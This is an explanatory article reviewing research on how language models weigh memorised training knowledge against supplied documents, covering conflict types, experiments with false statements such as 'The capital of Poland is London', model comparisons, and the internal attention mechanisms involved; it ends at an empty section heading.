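# How language models' memory of training data shapes their answers and decisions

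## What does a language model remember, and when does that clash with what it is told?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word (a "token"). Its answer to a question can draw on two sources. Parametric memory, or "memory" for short, is what the model learned in training and now holds in its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that make up the network. The context is everything the model receives when it answers, such as the question itself, a pasted contract, a patient's notes or a page of search results. Often the two agree, or only one of them bears on the question, but they clash when they supply different answers.

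### How facts end up in the weights

Training starts from a network with random weights and a very large collection of text. Given a stretch of that text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. Developers repeat this many times, and *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives 36 trillion tokens as the reported figure for the Qwen3 models. The network learns facts as a by-product of prediction, without anyone entering them. To predict the word after "The capital of Hungary is", for example, it needs something in its weights that favours Budapest. It learns associations and habits the same way, because the algorithm reinforces whatever makes the next token easier to predict, whether or not it is true.

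Training adjusts a model's weights toward a fact many more times if the fact appears in ten thousand documents than if it appears in ten. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each trivia question, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on questions with ten thousand. People who had the background text in front of them did best on the rare questions, which is evidence that those questions are not simply harder. The researchers also deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions and trained a smaller model from scratch. Its accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had lost the most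 text, so the link is very probably causal.

Newer models show the same pattern, with a qualification. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored whether each reference existed and fitted the topic. In 37 of the 38, scores tended to rise with the amount of literature on the topic. For 16 models of known size they fitted this curve:

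quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for how often the topic appears in training text), and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. With these coefficients, making a model ten times larger improves recall as much as multiplying the number of works on a topic by about 1,600. Smith and colleagues explain the curve in terms of signal and noise. A network holds more facts than it has separate room for, so the facts overlap and interfere. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, extra weights reduce the noise, and the model recalls the fact when the signal exceeds the noise. The curve accounts for about 60% of the variation, and the data do not rule out other explanations.

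The largest model in that test, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 published works. These two scores somewhat exaggerate the effect of the size of the literature. Across all 24 topics, the model's scores barely follow it (a correlation of 0.02), because most of its references are right whatever the topic. The school dropout topic also leaves the model few works to choose from when it must name ten. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the effect of how much is written about a subject also faded with capital cities. In 17 of their 31 models, a false statement was less likely to override the remembered capital when the country was one that people write about often, but this effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. Weak memory in large models increasingly seems to be a problem with obscure facts.

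When a model doesn't remember a fact, it still produces an answer. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models that Smith and colleagues tested, gave nine references for political science, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B gave an author called Smith for each of the 24 topics. These models remember the format of a citation far better than any particular citation.

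### Passages, facts and tendencies

People use the word "memory" for several things a model does, and the differences matter when the model is also given a document. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates two of them with cats. A model that reproduces the phrase "the cat's out of the bag" has memorised a passage word for word. A model that trained on an encyclopedia article about cats' eyes, and can then explain in its own words why cats see well in the dark, has memorised a fact. A third, looser kind of memory is a learned tendency, such as the association of a set of symptoms with the disease that usually causes them, pneumonia. The tendency may not appear in any single training document, and the model may never state it, but it still influences the answer.

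How well a model memorizes a text can differ from how well it can use the facts in it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on documents about invented events, so that no other text could supply the answers. Models trained on bare outlines of the facts learned to predict those outlines almost perfectly, but they improved less at answering questions about the facts than models trained on news stories, blog posts and encyclopedia entries about the same events. Variety may not be the whole explanation, because the set of outlines was also much smaller and the models saw each one more often. Scores also rose on questions about invented events that the researchers had kept out of training, so some of what looked like recall must have been a learned sense of how such stories tend to go.

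Medicine has examples of all three. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, studied general models further trained on medical text. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a training document and checked whether its continuation contained 30 consecutive tokens identical to the original. On clinical guidelines, the medical model Meditron-7B produced such a run 10.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the general model it was built from. On abstracts of medical papers, the two rates were nearly the same. The researchers then read 800 of Meditron's copied passages. They found that 118 contained drug information a doctor might want, such as instructions and side effects. Another 192 were the same disclaimer from the website WikiDoc, which describes its pages as an educational tool.

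Better evidence about tendencies comes from a second experiment, in which Li and colleagues trained models on 10,000 hospital records and tested them on 2,000 other patients. After training, Llama-3-Instruct put the right diagnosis first in 54.8% of cases, up from 48.6%. The model had no record of those patients to copy, so the gain had to come from regularities across patients, though part of it may reflect practice with the hospital's way of recording diagnoses. The same training also led the model to reproduce 3,192 pieces of protected personal information, mostly dates, ages and names. In a related model, diagnostic accuracy peaked after seven passes through the records and then fell, while copying continued to increase.

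How much memorisation is found in a model depends on how it is measured and on the task. In the medical study, looser measures, which accept near-copies and paraphrases, up to doubled the number of possible cases. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), which used strings from an artificial language, reports that frequent strings came first on a recall test, while other accepted measures gave a different order, sometimes the reverse. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), memorisation shows most strongly in factual question answering, and models rely more on generalisation in translation and reasoning.

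### Why a supplied document does not replace memory

A model's memory also stops at its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. Fouilhé and colleagues give an example from football. Argentina's men were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model with a cutoff before that match was trained on years of text naming Argentina as champions and none reporting Spain's win. If the cutoff fell shortly after the match, the training data would still cover Spain's title much less than Argentina's.

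The common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system fetches documents and places them in the context for the model to answer from. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes RAG as a way to make up for incomplete or outdated knowledge. Developers could instead change the weights, but continued training is expensive and can damage other knowledge, and editing single facts can alter related ones.

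RAG leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model computes each next token by running the whole context, including the retrieved document, through those weights. It still tends towards "Argentina", and the sentence about Spain has to outweigh that tendency. Even training that changes the weights leaves much of what the model memorized in place. Li and colleagues trained Meditron-7B further on medical exam questions, then compared the old and new versions. Of the guideline passages that at least one version could reproduce, both could reproduce between 62% and 87%, depending on how much text the researchers supplied as a prompt. In *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) conclude that a system using RAG will inevitably run into conflicts.

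### Three kinds of conflict

Xu and colleagues sort these conflicts into three kinds, and researchers still use their scheme. A museum will do for all of them.

- **Context-memory conflict.** A visitor pastes in the museum's new notice, which gives Monday as the closing day. Years of guidebooks in the training data give Tuesday.
- **Inter-context conflict.** A search returns two pages about the museum, one with a ticket price of €17 and the other with €22.
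- **Intra-memory conflict.** With no document at all, the model gives one founding year when the question is "When was the museum founded?" and another when it is "In what year did the museum open?"

A model's memory can contradict itself for several reasons. The training text may contain contradictions, which Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) reproduce in *Where Knowledge Collides* by training models on two biographies of the same fictional person that differ in one detail, such as the university. Random choice among likely next words also makes answers less consistent, as do edits to the weights that work for some phrasings of a question but not others. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which even GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, was inconsistent on 13% of commonsense questions when the wording changed.

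Many AI agents keep notes about a user or a project in files, which their makers also call "memory". Once the software pastes these notes into the prompt, they are context, so *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) treats a clash between an agent's notes and its written procedures as a form of inter-context conflict.

Context-memory conflict is the kind that researchers have studied most. Xu and colleagues trace it to two main causes: either the world has changed since training, so the document is right and the model's memory is out of date, or someone has planted a falsehood in the document, and memory may be the better guide. Augenstein and her group distinguish facts that never change from facts that change over time and facts that depend on one's viewpoint, so some questions have no single right answer. They also found that outright conflicts are rare in documents that real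 searches return, so test sets of manufactured contradictions make the problem look more common than it is.

### Two opposite errors

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) names the two ways a model can get a context-memory conflict wrong. In prior bias, the model keeps a wrong answer from memory although the document is right. In context bias, it adopts a wrong answer from the document although its memory was right. One of the paper's test questions asks for the maximum daily dose of extended-release oxybutynin, a bladder drug. If the correct dose is 30 mg, a model shows prior bias when it remembers 20 mg and answers 20 although the document gives 30. It shows context bias when it remembers 30 mg but answers 300 because of a misprint in the document.

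It is easy to eliminate either error alone. A model that ignores every document never repeats a misprint, so its context bias is zero, but it also never accepts a correction, so its prior bias is total. A model that copies every document has total context bias and no prior bias. If both models face a hundred conflicts, and the document is correct in half of them and wrong in the rest, each gets fifty right without any judgement. On a test with only faulty documents, the first model would get a perfect score. A low rate of one error therefore means little unless the rate of the other is also reported.

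### What to check before blaming memory

When a model is given the right document and still answers wrongly, memory is an obvious possible cause. An experimenter has to establish two things before concluding that memory caused the error.

To study a clash between memory and context, researchers need to know what the model remembers. The standard measure is the closed-book answer, which the model gives to the same question with no document supplied. It has to come from the model being tested, because models differ in what they remember. Without this check, results can be misread, as an experiment by Fouilhé and colleagues shows. They gave models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. On a similar test about who wrote certain books, the smaller models hardly ever answered from memory. But even without the false statement, the GPT-2 models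 and most of the Pythia models named no author correctly, so they had no correct memory for the statement to contradict. On capitals and official languages, all but the smallest models recalled at least 85% of the answers, so the false statements did conflict with what they remembered.

A closed-book answer shows only part of what a model's weights hold, so a model can get the question wrong and still hold the fact. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a probe of the network's internal state found the correct answer more often than the model wrote it, by 40 percentage points. The wording of a question can also shift a model's reliance on memory by tens of percentage points, so the question should keep the same form with and without the document, and testing several forms is better than testing one.

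We also need to check that the model can extract the answer from the document, since the passage may be long or the table confusing. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues built their set of invented events, they put each question to a model twice, "blind" with the question alone and "informed" with the document attached. If the model fails a question blind but passes it informed, it can get the answer from the text and not from memory. Invented facts are therefore a useful control. If a model also misreads documents about people who never existed, stored answers are not causing those errors.

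If a model gets a question wrong because it relied on memory instead of the document, its answer should match the one it gave without the document. In tests by Wu and colleagues, when the document was right and the model's earlier answer was wrong, Meta's Llama-3 repeated that earlier answer 4% of the time and gave a different wrong answer 17% of the time. Most of its errors in those cases therefore did not come from repeating what it remembered.

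## How often do models answer from memory against a document, and what tips the balance?

Early experiments seemed to conflict. In 2021, researchers found that models often kept a memorised answer when the passage they were given contradicted it. In 2023, another group found that models almost always followed the passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) summarises the first result as about 47% of answers coming from memory and the second as about 96% coming from the document. The original papers support the 96% figure better than the 47% figure.

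### Swapping names in a passage

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created conflicts between a model's memory and a document by swapping names in the document. One passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. They replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought in the First World War. They mainly tested T5, after training it on Natural Questions, a large set of questions that people typed into Google. They kept only the questions that T5 answered correctly with the original passage, so an answer of "Germany" after the swap suggested that the model was drawing on memory.

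They measured this with the memorisation ratio:

M = p₀ / (p₀ + pₛ)

Here p₀ is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and pₛ is the share on which it gives the substitute. On questions from T5's own training set, the ratio was 29.5%, the headline figure on Longpre and colleagues' conference poster. The ratio leaves out the many answers that match neither name. As a share of all answers, T5 gave the original up to 20% of the time, and a version trained on questions about news stories did so up to 75% of the time. In a sample of 40 answers that matched neither name, the model had invented 47.5%.

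In this experiment, T5 seems mostly to have been repeating answers from its training questions. The ratio was 27.1% when the original answer had appeared among those answers and 1.5% when it had not. The 1.5% is hard to interpret, though. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio may come from questions whose original answer the model never knew. Longpre and colleagues had checked what T5 could answer with the right passage, not what it could answer without a passage.

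How often T5 answered from memory instead of from the passage depended on how it was trained. A search system usually supplies the training passages, and some of them don't contain the answer. The worse the search system was, the more T5 later answered from memory, presumably because it had learned that passages often don't help. T5 answered from memory less when every training passage contained the answer. Adding passages with swapped names to the training data also cut the ratio of memorized answers, from 29.5% to 2.6%.

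Some of T5's reliance on memory was sensible. When the researchers put a name where the passage had a date or a number, the ratio rose to at least 83% on questions like those in training. Models relied less on memory when they were given more passages. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) extended the test to up to 100 passages per question, and when every passage contained the substitute, the rate of memorisation was still 2% to 15%.

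### Passages written to persuade

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models could easily dismiss a passage in which names had been swapped. For example, a sentence about the capital of the United States may still mention the Washington Monument after "Washington D.C." is changed to "London". They therefore had ChatGPT write new passages from scratch.

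The researchers first asked each of eight models a question with no document, and had it write the background that supported its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting a different answer. In one of these passages, it wrote that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cited the French government's website. To keep only firm memories, the researchers dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text. They then told the model to rely on the evidence and choose between its remembered answer, the opposing answer and "uncertain".

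When given two passages that contradicted its remembered answer and none that supported it, ChatGPT kept that answer in only 3.7% of the cases where it chose a side and followed the passages in the other 96%. The other seven models kept theirs in 1.7% to 15.8% of such cases. These were simple questions about people, places and creative works. On yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, two versions of the open model Vicuna kept their remembered answers much more often, in 32.1% and 44.9% of cases.

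The same models tended to answer from memory when Xie and colleagues swapped names in the passage, so the quality of the passage explains a good part of the gap between the 2021 and 2023 results. T5's training probably explains some of the rest. It is less clear which feature of the passage matters, because ChatGPT's passages are more emphatic and detailed as well as more coherent. The researchers also read 50 cases in which a model kept its remembered answer. They attributed 34 of them to an ambiguous passage, a leading question or a claim that common sense rules out.

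Models kept their remembered answers much more often when they were also given a passage that supported those answers. GPT-4 kept its remembered answer 8.9% of the time when given two opposing passages, but 65.4% of the time when given one passage on each side. With two opposing passages and one supporting passage, it still kept its answer 50.3% of the time. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, a tendency to give more weight to evidence that agrees with memory.

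The jump overstates the evidence for bias. An impartial reader given one passage on each side would pick each answer about half the time, so a rise from 9% to 50% could happen without any bias. By that standard GPT-4 did favour its memory, but ChatGPT, at 43.0%, leaned slightly towards the document, and five of the other models were between 51.7% and 58.4%. The preference for memory was larger on the reasoning questions, where two of the smaller models kept their answer about 85% of the time.

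A follow-up with ChatGPT is more convincing. Cutting the opposing passage down to its bare answer, without the argument for it, reduced ChatGPT's acceptance of that answer from 56.7% to 18.8%. Cutting the supporting passage in the same way hardly changed ChatGPT's preference for the remembered answer (42.7% before, 43.9% after).

A subject's popularity and, for some models, the order of the passages also affected how often models answered from memory. GPT-4 kept its remembered answer about 80% of the time on the most popular subjects, which probably appeared most often in its training data. Llama2-7B chose its remembered answer 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first and 82.8% when it came second, although the evidence was the same.

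### Real documents that correct a wrong memory

Both groups used made-up documents. In RAG, people usually hope that a real document will correct a model that is wrong. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, using six existing question sets. For each model, they kept the questions it got wrong without a document, then gave it a real text that contained the right answer. One question was which disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873. The model answered malaria, but the correct answer in the text was cholera.

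The three main models, all open models from 2023, kept their wrong answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. Two of them, Llama2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, switched to the right answer about 77% of the time on average. They gave a third answer about 21% of the time, but many of those answers were not real errors. Of 100 that the researchers checked by hand, 42 were in the wrong format and 23 were correct after all. Wu and colleagues similarly found that few of Llama-3's errors repeated what it had remembered.

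Crude scoring can overstate how often a model answers from memory against a document. When Kortukov and colleagues scored Llama2-7B by exact wording and didn't check that its earlier answer contradicted the document, the model appeared to keep that answer 2.1% to 9.2% of the time. Correcting both flaws lowered the range to 0.4% to 3.4%.

The few failures were more likely when the model's wrong answer also appeared in the document. For example, one document says that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests, and the model had already answered Beyoncé. The document mentioned Llama2-7B's original answer in 33% to 88% of the cases where the model kept it, compared with 5% to 28% of all conflicts.

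To test whether mentioning the wrong answer was responsible, the researchers added the model's wrong answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, this raised the share of wrong answers that Llama2-7B kept from 1.4% to 12.5%. Blanking out the wrong answer where it occurred in a document made models keep it less often but did not improve accuracy, so some of these models were also misreading the documents.

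Real documents often mention the old answer. A museum may well announce that it now closes on Mondays instead of Tuesdays, and a model that remembers Tuesday would then find that answer in the notice. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models ignoring retrieved documents is not a significant practical problem. Their results support this, but they tested models under favourable conditions. Each model got a single document that always contained the right answer, and was told to take the answer from it.

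### One false sentence and five recent models

Jeripity Venkata argues that experiments like these disagree because they put models in three different situations, which the paper calls regimes.

- **The document stands alone.** The model sees a document and a question, and what matters most is how coherent and convincing the document is.
- **Memory and document compete openly.** The model has already given its own answer, or has seen evidence for it, and what matters most is how well it knows the fact.
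- **The task decides.** The prompt tells the model which source to use. This draws on *Task Matters* (2025), which sorts tasks by the kind of knowledge they need.

Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions from PopQA, which also supplied Xie and colleagues' simple questions, and divided them into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The "document" was one sentence with a wrong answer, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of an obscure film by Gus Trikonis. Five models answered each question with no document, with the false sentence, and in two versions that first brought up the model's own answer. This took 8,970 calls to the models, and another 1,000 calls on 100 of the questions tested the effect of an instruction.

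The table gives each model's context-following rate, which is the share of cases in which it gave the document's answer, whether or not that answer was true.

| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
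| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

These sentences were all false, so a high rate here is not a success. Claude answered 52.0% of the questions correctly with no document, but could have answered at most 1% correctly with the false sentence before the question. The test included no true sentences, so it can't show whether these models would accept a correction more readily than a mistake.

Each document was also just an assertion with no source, date or argument, followed directly by the question. Someone who writes "The director of this film is David Nutter. Who directed this film?" may seem to be setting a premise, and a model that answers "David Nutter" may just be going along with it. People don't usually give a model a retrieved report or a contract that way.

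In the second column, the model answered the question first and was shown the false sentence in the next turn. Claude's rate fell by 14 points and DeepSeek's by 43. DeepSeek kept its own answer about a fifth of the time and gave neither that answer nor the false one about a quarter of the time.

Reminding a model of its answer in the same message ("You said...") had much less effect on the commercial models, and GPT-5.5 still followed the sentence 98.2% of the time. Jeripity Venkata concludes that a real conflict arises only when the model itself has given the answer in an earlier turn. But the two-turn version also introduced the sentence with "New source disagrees", and that warning may account for part of the drop.

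#### Well-known facts

After giving their own answers, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Llama followed the false sentence less often on popular subjects than on obscure ones. Claude's rate fell from 95.3% on the least viewed subjects to 71.7% on the most viewed, GPT-5.5's from 94.6% to 71.0%, and Llama's from 84.6% to 53.8%. Gemini's barely changed, from 96.0% to 94.5%. (The paper's safety discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for famous facts, but the results table shows that it is the rate for obscure ones.)

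Popularity may be a proxy for another factor, such as whether the model's own answer was right to begin with. In the one-message version, Llama followed the false sentence 83.0% of the time when its own answer had been wrong and 56.6% when it had been right. It therefore kept its correct answers more often than its wrong ones, which is more useful than the reverse. The other four models showed no reliable difference.

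Jeripity Venkata also tested whether a model resists a document less when people often edit the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and found no effect. Most of the questions in that test were about facts that don't change, such as who directed a film. Augenstein and colleagues used a set that included changeable facts, and found they could predict a model's resistance better from whether a fact changes than from how popular it is.

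#### Instructions

Telling the models which source to use had the largest effect. When they were told to use only the document, all five gave the false answer in almost every case. When the models were told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%, although the document still contained the false sentence. Llama and DeepSeek followed this instruction less consistently, and DeepSeek still gave the false answer in 70.8% of cases. Popularity still mattered under this instruction, with Claude's rate falling from 11.8% on the obscure subjects to zero on the famous ones.

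This also helps explain the earlier results. Xie and colleagues and Kortukov and colleagues both told their models to answer from the text, so the high rates at which the models did so partly measure how well they follow instructions.

The three regimes are useful for sorting experiments, but the models don't fit them neatly. Llama's rate of following a lone document fell from 94.7% on obscure subjects to 72.0% on famous ones, although the framework predicts that popularity should matter little in that condition. Some of the false sentences were absurd, such as one that made an Assyrian king the father of the American senator Rand Paul, but in most of the cases where Llama didn't follow the document, it had memorized the correct answer. Gemini showed almost no effect of popularity where the framework predicts one. The claim that coherence matters most for a lone document rests on the older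 studies, because Jeripity Venkata never varied the quality of the sentence.

### "The capital of Poland is London"

A simpler experiment lets researchers change one thing at a time. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) devised the test that uses false capitals, such as London for Poland. They paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of all the others, which gave almost 63,000 prompts. They mainly used the Pythia models, whose training text is public, so they could count how often each country and city appears in it.

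The more often a country appeared in the training data, the more often the models gave its real capital instead of the false one they were shown. Larger models gave the real capital more often than smaller ones, first for the most common countries and then, as size increased, for rarer ones. Models were also more likely to give the false capital when it was Palikir, the little-known capital of Micronesia, than when it was Beijing. Longpre and colleagues had found the reverse with people's names, where T5 gave a famous substitute more often than an obscure one. Perhaps the models connect Beijing too firmly with China to name it as another country's capital, but neither experiment tested that.

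Yu and colleagues also got Pythia-1.4B to give the false capital 88% of the time by reversing and weakening the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text.

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on 31 models and added five other kinds of fact, such as the sport an athlete plays and the founder of a company. They confirmed the main trends, with many exceptions, and found that a model's preference becomes clear only in the second half of its layers.

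#### Size and frequency

Larger models relied on memory more. Across all 31 models and six kinds of fact, the rank correlation between a model's size and its share of remembered answers was +0.53, where +1 would mean that ranking the models by size and by reliance on memory gave the same order. Longpre and colleagues had seen the same trend in T5. On questions like those in training, its memorisation ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million weights to 11 billion.

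Part of this effect probably comes from larger models having memorized more facts. The correlation was weakest for capitals (+0.48) and official languages (+0.43), which nearly all the models had memorized. It was between +0.77 and +0.81 for the other four kinds of fact, and for some of those the small models had no memorized answers. The trend isn't universal. Kortukov and colleagues cite an experiment with swapped names in which larger GPT-3 models adopted the substitute answer more often than smaller ones.

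Each of the 17 models that showed the effect of frequency had a moderate correlation and a gap of at least five points between the rarest and most common countries. Pythia-12B gave the remembered capital 10.9% of the time for the rarest tenth of countries and 74.5% for the most common tenth. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 11.4% and 9.3%. Qwen3's training text was about 120 times as large as Pythia's, so even the rare countries may have appeared in it often enough for frequency to make little difference. That text is also not public, so Fouilhé and colleagues estimated frequency from general word counts, which may not match it.

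#### Training after the first stage

After training a model on next-word prediction, developers usually train it further to follow instructions or to reason. This post-training had no consistent effect on how often models answered from memory. In the Qwen3 models, it lowered the share of remembered answers by 12.7 percentage points on average. In the Ministral-3 family, the instruction-following versions gave remembered answers 20.9 points more often than the base models, and the reasoning versions 5.0 points less often.

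Those averages combine effects in opposite directions. On questions about who wrote a book, post-training cut the share of answers from memory by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 61.6 points in the instruction-following Ministral-3 of the same size. The test conditions may contribute to this difference, because Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model the same plain text, without the chat format that the post-trained versions are trained to use, and allowed only ten tokens for the answer, too few for a reasoning model to reason first.

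#### What surrounds the false statement

Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting it made every model follow the document more often. The median gain was 19 percentage points. The gain was tiny in GPT-2, which already followed the bare sentence over 85% of the time, and reached 57 points in Qwen3-Base-8B, which went from 39% to 97%. This is the most consistent result in the replication, and it agrees with what Xie and colleagues found.

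The content of a document only partly explains how models answer, at least in the Pythia models. When Fouilhé and colleagues put a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question, the share of Pythia-2.8B's answers that gave the false capital rose from 29% to 93%. Unrelated text had mixed effects in other models, and in one Ministral-3 model it reduced false answers by 38.8 percentage points. Repetition had a more consistent effect within the Pythia family, where stating the falsehood twice brought the rate of false answers to between 85% and 97% in models of every size.

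A small model can have a very high context-following rate without using what the context means, which is closer to copying than to belief. When the statement was changed to "The capital of Poland is not London", the smallest Pythia model preferred the false capital 97% of the time, slightly more often than before. The rate for Pythia-12B, the largest, fell from 51% to 9%.

#### The wording of the question

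Fouilhé and colleagues give two figures for the effect of wording. In the abstract, they report a change of up to 80 percentage points, which matches a comparison within the Pythia family of how often different wordings led to the document's answer. In the body of the paper, they report 95 points, which is the result for a single model, Qwen3-14B, in a comparison of five wordings across all 31 models.

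When the prompt gave a false statement about a capital and then asked "What is the capital of Poland?" in a question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B never preferred the remembered capital to the false one. When the prompt instead followed the same statement with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the model preferred the remembered capital 95.0% of the time. The same change in wording shifted this rate by only 7 to 16 percentage points in the older GPT-2 models.

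"Of course" suggests that the answer is common knowledge, while a question right after a statement looks like a reading exercise. Yu and colleagues noted that their prompt doesn't make clear which answer it calls for. Some of the effect of wording may therefore work like the explicit instructions in Jeripity Venkata's test, by changing how the model interprets the task.

### Is reliance on memory a stable trait?

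A model that relies on memory more than others in one test may not do so in the next. Of the five models, DeepSeek V3 followed the document's false sentence least often after giving its own answer, but most often when told to disregard the document. Gemini followed the false sentence almost every time by default, but could ignore the document when told to.

The best evidence for a lasting difference between models comes from the three instruction-following Ministral-3 models. They often answered from memory when shown only a bare false statement, and they followed a fluent passage just 71% to 76% of the time, while every other model did so more than 80% of the time. Yet changing the wording of the question shifted even the smallest model's results by 67 points. The prompt and the document often matter more than any tendency a model can have.

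A statement such as "this model follows its documents 98% of the time" therefore describes a model in a particular test. It may not hold in a hospital or law firm that uses different instructions, longer documents and conversations in which the model has already given an opinion. Knowing how a system will behave there requires testing it with its actual prompts and realistic documents, some right and some wrong.

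## What happens inside the network when memory and document disagree?

Given the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?", a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary in a single pass through the network. Support for Warsaw from memory and support for London from the prompt build up in the same calculation, rather than one after the other, and the token with the higher score normally becomes the answer.

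### From prompt to answer

Most of today's leading language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. GPT-2 XL, an older model that researchers often study, has 48. The network first turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers. Every layer takes these lists as input and adds its output to them, so each list is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the channel that connects all the parts of the network. The model predicts the next token from the sum at the last position in the prompt.

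Attention heads and feed-forward layers both add to the sum. Some of an attention head's weights determine which earlier positions it reads from, and others determine what it passes on. A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. Each of its neurons responds to a pattern, such as a mention of Poland, and adds information associated with that pattern. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) starts from earlier evidence that feed-forward layers hold facts and that some attention heads copy words from the prompt.

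Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, worked out the order of events by disabling parts of GPT-2 XL and measuring how much the probability of its answer changed. On a prompt like the one about Poland, their account runs as follows:

1. In the early layers, feed-forward layers add information to the words of the prompt, including facts about Poland.
2. Attention heads then carry the question to the last position, first that it asks for a capital and then that it concerns Poland.
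3. In roughly the second half of the network, other heads bring in the two candidate answers. Some draw Warsaw from the word "Poland", and others copy "London" from the false statement.

When GPT-2 XL answered from memory, blocking the last position from reading the false capital made the remembered answer more likely, while blocking it from reading the country's name in the same false statement made that answer less likely. So although the false capital in a statement about Poland hinders the model's recall of Warsaw, the mention of Poland helps it.

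The scores in this table are invented, to show how the contributions combine.

| Contribution (invented scores) | Warsaw | London |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers | +4 | +1 |
| Heads reading from "Poland" | +3 | 0 |
| Heads reading from "London" | 0 | +7 |
| **Total** | **7** | **8** |

The model converts scores to probabilities with an exponential function, so a lead of one point makes London about 2.7 times as likely as Warsaw. If the copying heads added 5 points instead of 7, Warsaw would lead 7 to 6, even though the network's stored knowledge of Poland would not have changed.

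The division of work is less neat in real networks. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head that can itself turn a country's name into its capital, so feed-forward layers are not the only place where facts are stored. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that several types of head contribute to recalling a single fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. Some respond to the athlete, some to the word "sport" and some to both. These heads can also add support for facts the question didn't ask about.

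### Reading the provisional answer

A network normally converts its running sum into scores only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion after an earlier layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it skipped the remaining layers. (A "logit" is a token's score before the model turns it into a probability.)

Fouilhé and colleagues compared the probabilities of the remembered and the false capital at every layer, using 500 prompts in each condition. In every model family, the model's preference became clear only in the second half of its layers. Ortu and colleagues saw much the same in GPT-2 small, where a clear gap opened after the fifth of its 12 layers and then widened.

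The first half of the network may still affect the outcome. Jin and colleagues found that disabling early feed-forward layers had a large effect on the answer. The lens is least reliable in early layers, where the running sum may hold information in a form that the final conversion can't decode. It can also give puzzling readings late in the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, about half of each answer's final score appeared in the last layer, which Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues could not explain in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025).

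The lens also shows only correlations. A head's output may favour London on the prompts where the model answers London, but the head may make no difference to the answer. To find out, researchers have to change the head and see whether the answer changes. An explanation must also predict what the head will do on untried prompts. Several of the best-known results in this area pass the causal test but fail, at least partly, as explanations.

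### Memory heads and context heads

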